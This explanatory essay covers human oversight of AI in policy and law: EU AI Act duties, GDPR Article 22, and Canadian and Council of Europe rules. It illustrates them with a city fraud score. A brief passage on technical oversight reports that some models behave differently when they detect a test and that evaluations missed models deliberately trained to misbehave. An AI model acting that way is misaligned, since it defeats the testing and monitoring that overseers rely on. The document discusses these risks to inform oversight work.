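# Human oversight of AI as a policy concept, and the part communities and the public can play in it

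## What human oversight means in AI policy

In AI policy, human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor the use of an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers have written it into data protection law and AI statutes, and international bodies have included it in their codes of ethics. For algorithms in government alone, Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gathered 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend some form of it. The meaning is clear enough in the simplest case, where a trained official checks what a machine proposes, but much less settled when the question is which people should do the overseeing.

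Suppose a city handles 10,000 applications for benefits a year, or about forty each working day. A computer system scores each application for the risk of fraud. A high score sends the file to investigators and delays the payment, though a caseworker may override any score. The caseworker is the most obvious overseer, but the welfare agency and the city council also oversee the system. The agency chose it, decided how high a score must be to start an investigation, and can withdraw it. The council pays for it and could forbid it. The people being scored have none of these powers, although they may be the first to know that a score is based on an old address or a job that ended in March.

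### Individual, institutional and public oversight

Each of these answers describes a different kind of oversight. In individual oversight, a person, such as the caseworker, reviews particular outputs or decisions of a system. In institutional oversight, a body, such as the agency's management or the city council, decides whether an organisation may use a system at all, and on what conditions. In public oversight, affected people or the wider public take part, directly or through representatives they trust. A panel of benefit claimants with a vote on the fraud score would be public oversight. The council is harder to classify because it is an institution whose members are also elected representatives. Its vote counts as public oversight to the extent that the people scored trust councillors to act for them.

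Official definitions of human oversight tend to start from the individual operator. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS acknowledges that oversight can also take place before a system goes into use, but it concentrates on the period of operation because an operator can then still act before an output takes effect. For example, a system that checks eligibility for welfare should detect a file that does not fit its criteria, such as one where income records conflict with the income the applicant declared, and pass it to a person.

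A person in that position has a limited view. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe a working group on software that matches job applicants to jobs. The group separated the risk that one match is wrong from the risk of discrimination that builds up over many matches, and concluded that oversight has to cover both individual matches and the algorithm's overall performance. The same holds for the fraud score. If it runs too high for people who have recently moved house, a caseworker who reads one such file sees an address that does not match and a score that looks reasonable. Only somebody who compares thousands of files, or hears from many of the people concerned, is likely to notice the pattern.

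In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS cites this as an example of overseers without authority. The problem also lay in the algorithm itself rather than in individual grades, so the remedy was a decision about the algorithm.

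### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A second set of terms classifies oversight by the person's relation to the machine's output. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human in command, people keep authority over the whole system, including what it is for and whether to use it. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents all three as acceptable approaches and adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

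The right approach depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) assign human-in-the-loop oversight to clinical decision support, where a doctor's timely judgment can prevent an injury. They assign human-on-the-loop oversight to financial fraud detection, where periodic intervention can contain the risk without slowing operations, and human-in-command oversight to public policy and defence. In a checklist for public bodies that automate decisions, the EDPS (2026) likewise asks for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

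Judged by risk, the city's system needs a human in the loop, although under this scheme fraud detection would otherwise suggest a human on the loop. A bank that wrongly blocks a card payment can usually release it quickly, but a city that wrongly holds up a benefit may leave a family unable to pay the rent. The words "a caseworker may override each score" don't make clear which kind of oversight the city has, and two cities could adopt them as policy and run quite different systems. If nothing happens to an application until the caseworker signs, she is in the loop. If the payment stops by default and she has to act to release it, she is on the loop, and the machine's score stands whenever she falls behind.

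Human-in-command is the most loosely defined of the terms. Kandikatla and Radeljić introduce it as governance-level authority over a system's objectives, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. That researcher is hard to tell apart from a human in the loop. The governance sense is more useful, and in the city it amounts to institutional oversight by the head of the agency.

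None of the three terms specifies whom the human overseer answers to, and a city could satisfy all of them with its own staff. The people being scored have a role only in a longer list that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg drew up for the Dagstuhl seminar, which includes human review of an output after someone contests it. The affected person starts that review, but an official still carries it out.

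### UNESCO's definition and Green's

Two texts from the early 2020s define the scope of human oversight in opposite ways. One is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. Under paragraph 35, states should make sure that a person or an existing legal entity can be held ethically and legally responsible for "any stage" of an AI system's life cycle. Human oversight in this paragraph therefore refers "not only to individual human oversight, but to inclusive public oversight, as appropriate".

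The UNESCO paragraph moves from responsibility to public oversight without explaining the step. The best reconstruction relies on the phrase "any stage". In UNESCO's account, the life cycle of a system runs from research and design through financing and use to termination. Most of those stages produce no output for a caseworker to review, so if somebody must be answerable throughout, oversight has to include more than reviewing outputs. This is a good argument for institutional oversight, but it does not show that the public must take part, since an agency can be legally answerable without ever asking a claimant's opinion. Paragraph 47 does support public participation. It treats the participation of different stakeholders throughout the life cycle as necessary for inclusive governance and calls for "meaningful participation by marginalized groups". The commitment is still soft, because states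 apply the Recommendation voluntarily and "as appropriate" lets each of them judge when to involve the public.

Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, takes the narrower view in the first footnote of his article. He defines "human oversight" as "human judgment at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision", and gives the example of a judge deciding whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He distinguishes this from more democratic and institutional forms of human governance of algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces.

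Green supports public participation, though his footnote may suggest otherwise. His article criticizes reliance on individual reviewers and proposes a two-stage procedure instead. An agency must first justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm, and it may not use the algorithm until that justification has passed public review. In substance, he asks for more public involvement than UNESCO does, since the public can reject the agency's justification. He defines "oversight" narrowly because he wants to test the assumption that a person at the point of decision can catch the machine's errors, which would be impossible if the definition also included councils and task forces.

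The disagreement is partly verbal, because Green uses "human oversight" to mean individual oversight, while UNESCO uses it to cover both individual and public oversight. But the difference also matters in practice. If a city promises "human oversight" of its fraud score, assigning a caseworker fulfills that promise in Green's sense, but in UNESCO's sense the city may still owe claimants a hearing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses the narrower sense, since it covers only part of what people call oversight, as Lauber-Rönsberg points out. Researchers, however, continue to broaden the term. In another talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described the "everyday oversight" of users who investigate and document the failures of algorithms on their own initiative.

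### Human control as a political slogan

Politicians have broadened the idea further. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should inform governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have reason to be confident that AI does good.

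Burnham's concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human direction. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, summed up the danger as the removal of "humans from the loop". The loop here is the whole process of AI research, rather than a caseworker's review of a file. Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape the future of AI, but under the proposed guardrails governments, developers and experts act, while the public receives information and gains confidence. This is institutional oversight on the public's behalf, and the public itself oversees AI at most indirectly, through elections.

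Five days earlier, a dispute among AI companies had centered on the same words. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills attributed the claim about employees to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. For the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Mills drew on public remarks, including a February 2026 interview in which he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even where they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of human control. Anthropic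 replied that Amodei has often advocated such control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei responded the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as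 "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products.

That last complaint has some force no matter who makes it, because a call for human control commits nobody to anything until it specifies which humans should have control, and over what. Amodei's own distinction between tasks and governing runs into this problem. A machine could complete the task of scoring a benefit application from beginning to end, but scoring it is also an act of government towards the applicant. Much of public administration consists of acts that are both, so the distinction does not sort them.

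### What oversight is for

The two sides disagree about what human control is for. According to Mills, those who would hand over life-critical decisions argue from self-driving cars, saying that it makes little sense for people to keep driving once the machine is statistically safer. This argument treats human control as a way to avoid harm, which people should give up when something else avoids more harm. Amodei appealed to a value that no safety record can outweigh when he wrote, in the post that Castro quotes, that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Policies on human oversight contain both lines of thought, usually without separating them, as well as a third.

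Policymakers most often say that the purpose of human oversight is to prevent harm. This is the declared aim of Article 14 of the AI Act, and Langer and colleagues include it in their definition of oversight as monitoring and intervention aimed at sufficiently mitigating risks. Oversight with this purpose is justified only by its results. The caseworker's role is worthwhile if her overrides remove wrong scores without replacing too many correct ones with mistakes. If a second automatic check prevented harm better, harm prevention alone would give the city no reason to prefer her.

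Protecting autonomy and dignity is a reason for human oversight even when an automated decision is correct. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, whether or not those decisions are wrong. Green traces this concern to the principle that government should respond to the circumstances of individual people, which a fixed rule cannot do however accurate it is on average. A claimant might therefore object to a correct score if nobody had considered her case. Policies differ, though, on whose autonomy they aim to protect. In 2019 the European Commission wrote of helping individuals make better-informed choices and put the user's wellbeing at the centre. In the city, the user is the caseworker.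 The claimant doesn't use the system or make choices with it, so it could fully respect the caseworker's autonomy without protecting the claimant's.

The remaining purpose is to keep someone accountable. UNESCO's paragraph 35 starts with this purpose, and paragraph 36 adds that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. The Recommendation accepts that people may choose to cede control in limited contexts, but as a rule not over life and death, which puts it at odds with Amodei's remark of February 2026. Accountability can conflict with the other purposes, because a person may be available to take the blame without being able to prevent anything. The EDPS warns against adding a human to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Kandikatla and Radeljić apply the term "moral crumple zone" to medicine, where clinicians and even patients may take the blame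 for failures that began in an opaque system.

Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz proposed a condition at the Dagstuhl seminar that would rule this out. An overseer needs enough control over the system and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and fitting intentions. They hold that meeting this condition is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions, so someone without the control or knowledge is neither an effective overseer nor fairly blamed. The city's caseworker has forty files a day and perhaps no explanation of how the score is produced. If she lets a wrong one through, her name is on the file, but the agency that set the threshold and the council that paid for the system took the decisions that made the mistake likely.

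## What the law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of certain risky systems, so a machine may score people as long as somebody can watch and correct it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, instead restricts decisions that a machine takes alone. A benefits agency that uses a fraud score must have a caseworker who can override it under the AI Act, and her involvement may exempt the agency entirely from the GDPR's restriction.

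### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. It covers high-risk systems, which are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or border control, and those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

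For the fraud score, a built-in safeguard might be a lock that keeps payments going until the caseworker confirms a hold. A specified safeguard might be an instruction for a second official to look at every file with a recent change of address. The instruction costs the provider almost nothing and works only if the agency follows it. Article 14 does not rank either type above the other.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. The caseworker would need to know, for instance, that the score relies on an address register that is slow to record house moves. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

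Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, which is easy to get wrong. A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of fraud, or that the application looks more suspicious than 80% of the others. Suppose 100 of the city's 10,000 applications are fraudulent and all 100 score above 80 on the second scale. About 2,000 applications score that high, so only one in twenty of them is fraudulent. A caseworker who mistook the rank for a probability would treat 1,900 honest applicants as probably fraudulent.

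Finally, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A safe state for a factory robot usually means standing still, but its meaning is less obvious for a fraud score. If the score stops, payments could go out unchecked, which is safer for claimants, or be held until the system runs again to protect the budget. Article 14 does not specify which of these counts as safe. It also does not require one person to have all these abilities, so the caseworker might override scores while only the head of her unit can stop the system.

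An overseer who has all the listed abilities but never uses them breaks no rule in Article 14. Much therefore depends on how regulators interpret the word "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. A checklist would confirm that the caseworker's screen has an override button. In an empirical test, evaluators could put wrong scores in her files and count how many she corrects, but Article 14 doesn't specify how many would be enough.

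The provider may also lack information that the overseer needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into guiding questions for recruitment software that relies on another company's language model. They found that gaps in the model developer's disclosures can make it harder for the software provider to prove compliance, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. If the city's vendor had built the fraud score on another company's model, an explanation would have to pass from the developer to the vendor and then to the agency before it reached the caseworker.

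### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. A camera that checks the faces of passers-by against a watch list would qualify. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

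The same paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove the second check in settings where a wrong match may lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

Article 26 requires police who use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect to obtain authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding, either in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the related personal data. This is one of the few oversight rules in the Act that give a body outside the deployer binding power over a particular use.

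The Act does not require a second checker or outside authorisation for the fraud score. It has stricter safeguards against misidentifying people than against wrongly flagging honest claimants for fraud.

### What the deployer must arrange

Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, while Article 26 requires deployers to use them according to their instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the benefits agency, competence would include knowing both the benefit rules and the weaknesses of the score. Authority would mean that the caseworker can release a payment without first persuading a supervisor. Support should include time to review each file. If one caseworker spends a full eight-hour day reviewing all forty of the day's files, she has twelve minutes for each.

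The Act sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. It is therefore initially up to the agency's management to decide whether twelve minutes is enough. In *Better together?* (2025), Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, three legal scholars in Leuven, list lack of time among the objections to relying on human overseers, along with over-reliance on the machine and too little knowledge to challenge it. They criticise the Act for how it divides oversight duties between provider and deployer, for lacking provisions on organisational oversight, and for not specifying how long oversight should last.

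They credit the Act with answering some of these objections, partly through its separate rule on AI literacy. Lawmakers have since weakened that rule. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must support its development, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes a new sentence under which they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 still requires training for overseers.

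Article 26 also requires the deployer to make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, which would give the city a reason to fix its address register. The deployer must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

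An agency carrying out these duties could find a pattern such as the high scores for people who have recently moved, and it might then have to suspend the system rather than correct files one by one. But deployers base their monitoring on the provider's instructions, and if these don't mention house moves, the agency may never compare the scores of people who have moved with those of people who haven't.

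A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways this happens: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially, and changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A city that bought a general-purpose assistant for drafting letters and then used it to score applications for fraud would probably fall under the third. It would then itself have to meet the requirements of Article 14.

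### Which systems the duties cover

The provider is the first to decide whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists certain uses that give access to essential public services as high-risk, and Annex III of the Act names systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A vendor might still argue that its fraud score is only advice and that a caseworker makes the real decision.

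The European Commission's draft guidelines reject the argument that human involvement keeps a system from being classified as high-risk. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system. The law requires oversight because a system is high-risk. If oversight also removed that status, any provider could avoid the duty of effective oversight by promising some oversight. The Commission also considers it insufficient for a provider to exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service when its examples or marketing promote those uses.

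The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, and a score that uses personal data to predict whether a particular claimant is cheating is clearly profiling.

The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were due on 2 February 2026 and came out in draft on 19 May, Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The public could comment until 23 July, before formal adoption, according to the Commission's online summary, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft covers only classification, and separate guidance on what Articles 14 and 26 require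 in practice is to follow.

### When the duties apply

The rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in the regulated products of Annex I from 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

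The Act will generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new dates, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the city's fraud score is running before December 2027, the agency may have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a second city could install the same unchanged software in 2029 and benefit too. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that the regulation does not specify which changes are significant enough to end the exemption. This uncertainty matters for a fraud score, which an agency may want to retrain on new data every year.

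The missing standards would give providers a more concrete target. A harmonised standard is a technical norm whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Human oversight therefore has no harmonised standard yet, and providers have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means.

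### The limit on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where legislation authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on the legislation exception, which requires "suitable measures" to protect people but does not list them, so a claimant's right to a human reviewer may depend on national law.

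Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the city's system automatically holds a payment whenever the score passes a threshold, no person has made that decision, and a delay that leaves a family unable to pay the rent is arguably serious enough for Article 22 to apply. If the agency then requires a caseworker to click "confirm" before each hold, a person has nominally made the decision, and the agency can argue that Article 22 no longer applies. People would then lose the article's safeguards, even though their payments are held for the same reasons as before.

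The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this move. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, they said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This reading of the law is sound but hard to enforce, because the claimant receives a letter with an official's name on it and cannot tell whether that official spent twelve minutes on her file or ten seconds.

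In an example from the EDPS, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. It recommends that deployers presume a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. The line is difficult to draw in a case like Durham's, because a careful officer who usually finds the tool right may agree with it as often as a careless one who never checks.

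The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted, people would lose protection against the company that had in fact determined the outcome and held the information about it. Corrêa and colleagues cite the judgment as one of two in which the Court tied meaningful human intervention to fairness.

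The Court considered how much the score determines the result, rather than who signs the decision. If the city's caseworkers confirm nearly every hold, a claimant could argue that the score is the real decision. The analogy is imperfect because the Court was closing a gap that arose when SCHUFA produced the scores and separate companies acted on them, whereas the benefits agency may do both. A city that buys its scores from an outside firm is closer to the facts of the case. Either way, the claimant would need evidence of how often caseworkers depart from the score, which the agency holds.

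The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, rewrote this rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a nominal reviewer is not enough. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

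The same reform relaxed the restriction. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful in the UK if the organisation informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health information in a disability claim. For most other benefits, a British council could let the machine hold payments on its own if the council had a lawful basis for using the data and offered these safeguards. A human would get involved afterwards, when a claimant contests the decision, so claimants who do not understand the letter or have no time to object might never reach one.

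### Canada and the Council of Europe

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions when the likely harm is greater. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments, not cities. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places it on one of four levels, from level I for brief, easily reversed effects to level IV for irreversible ones. In the directive's original form, departments could let systems at levels I and II make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people had to intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision.

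This is more definite than the AI Act, which requires that somebody be able to override a system but does not generally require a person to decide. It is also harder for a department to avoid the rules by adding a nominal reviewer, because the directive covers systems that recommend decisions as well as those that make them. The oversight required depends largely on the level assigned to the system. A department with a fraud score like the city's could describe a held payment as a short, reversible delay and place the score at level II, where no human has to be involved. If it counted the evictions that may follow a missed rent payment, the score would belong at level III. The department completes the questionnaire itself, so it has considerable influence over how much oversight it must provide.

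The original directive also required approval before a level III or level IV system could operate. The head of the department had to approve level III systems, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued the directive, had to approve level IV systems. This is binding institutional oversight, but the government exercises it over itself.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is far more general. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the convention binds the states that ratify it. Article 8 obliges them to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. It does not prescribe a human reviewer, a list of abilities or a number of checkers. The convention covers public authorities and companies that act for them, but each state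 may choose how to address risks from other private companies.

A state could satisfy Article 8 of the convention with a caseworker, an inspectorate or a public panel. The convention's idea of oversight is therefore broader than the AI Act's, but also easier to satisfy with very little. Under Article 19, which comes closer to public oversight, states are to seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation "as appropriate", the same loose qualifier as in UNESCO's Recommendation.

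### Whom the overseer answers to

Under the AI Act, the provider decides which oversight measures to build in and writes the instructions for the rest. The deployer then picks the overseer, trains her and sets her workload. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives affected people a say in choosing her or in what she should look for. Article 26 does require the deployer to tell people when they are subject to a system listed in Annex III that makes or assists in decisions about them.

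Other provisions add safeguards without changing who appoints the human overseer. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use, and Articles 85 and 86 provide for complaints and explanations afterwards. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further by involving workers' representatives in evaluating automated decisions on digital labour platforms. Under the GDPR, people can sometimes insist on human intervention in their own case, but the organisation that made the decision provides the person who intervenes.

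This arrangement is defensible because an employer can train and discipline its overseers and hold them to the law, while a caseworker chosen by claimants might favour them. Litigants do not choose their judge either, but a judge is independent of both sides, whereas the caseworker works for one of them. Her agency wants to prevent fraud and clear its files as well as to treat claimants fairly. If claimants' groups learn that the address register is months out of date, they can write to the agency asking that she release every payment held up by a recent move, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 obliges the agency to reply or to change her instructions.

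## How policy oversight differs from technical oversight of models

Technical oversight means the methods developers use to supervise a model's behaviour: evaluations before release, automated monitors during use, and aids for people who must judge work they could not easily check alone. Policy oversight, which can be individual, institutional or public, deals with how organisations use a system and what happens to people as a result. For example, caseworkers and claimants can see how a fraud score affects people, but not how the model behind it would behave on the next thousand files, which its developer can test.

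### Evaluations and monitors

An evaluation is a test of a model, usually before release. The fraud score's vendor might run it on 5,000 applications that investigators have already settled, and count the frauds it finds and the honest claimants it flags. Developers of general-purpose models also test for unwanted behaviour, such as helping with cyberattacks or giving false reports about the model's own work.

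A good test result is weaker evidence than it looks. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

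An automated monitor is software, often a second AI model, that watches a system while people are using it. It can inspect the system's inputs, outputs and internal computations, as well as the reasoning the system writes before answering. If it detects trouble, it can log the event, block the output, alert a person or shut the system down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes such mechanisms as widely used and often effective, but imperfect, especially against people who try to defeat them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

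### Scalable oversight

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of scalable oversight. The first, from 2016, is the problem of training models well with limited human oversight. The second, from 2022, is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. A caseworker with twelve minutes per file has the first problem. If she had to check a model's analysis of a self-employed applicant's accounts without knowing accounting, she would have the second, and more time might not solve it.

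Some methods divide a hard judgment into easier ones, or give an AI system written principles for judging another system's answers, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes. Others have people or models check the steps of an answer as well as its result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that checking steps works best in mathematics, where each step has a verifiable answer, and that open-ended work often lacks such answers. A caseworker could check the arithmetic of a benefit award line by line, but deciding whether two people live together as a couple requires judging their whole situation. A model can also critique another model's work. Such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cautions that the critics sometimes invent problems.

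In a method called debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who must accept or reject one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. The caseworker's position is much the same, except that she may not be able to question the system that produced the fraud score.

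*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and consultancy in experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments that few laypeople know about, and about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help; accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When AI models judged, one improved from 85% to 90%, while another fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

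This is encouraging for debate, but 57.6% is still close to the 50% that guessing would achieve on a question with two possible answers. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production. For now, scalable oversight is mostly a research programme, and a city could not buy it as a safeguard for its caseworkers.

### Five points of comparison

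*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers and illustrates them with a hospital. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report. A system designer notices that the model's accuracy is drifting over many cases and retrains it. A compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports. The designer's work is technical oversight, while the radiologist and the compliance officer carry out policy oversight. The officer still depends on the designer to do the retraining.

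| | Technical oversight | Policy oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model's behaviour | The system's use and its effects on people |
| Overseers | Developers and outside evaluators, with automated monitors | Trained staff, managers, regulators and courts, and sometimes affected people |
| Standard | The developer's intentions, expressed as test scores and error rates | Law, rights and what the public will accept |
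| Timing | During training, before release and in operation | From the decision to adopt a system until its withdrawal |
| Response to a fault | Retrain or restrict the model, block an output, or shut the system down | Override a decision, change the conditions of use, or forbid the use |

The standards are the hardest to reconcile. A vendor can count a model's mistakes wherever it knows the right answers, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) observes that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Test scores can also hide whom the mistakes affect. Suppose the fraud score is wrong about 4% of the city's 10,000 applicants. It could be wrong about 2% of the 9,000 who have stayed at the same address and 22% of the 1,000 who have recently moved. An engineer can easily calculate the 22% figure, but only after somebody has decided that recent movers are a group worth checking.

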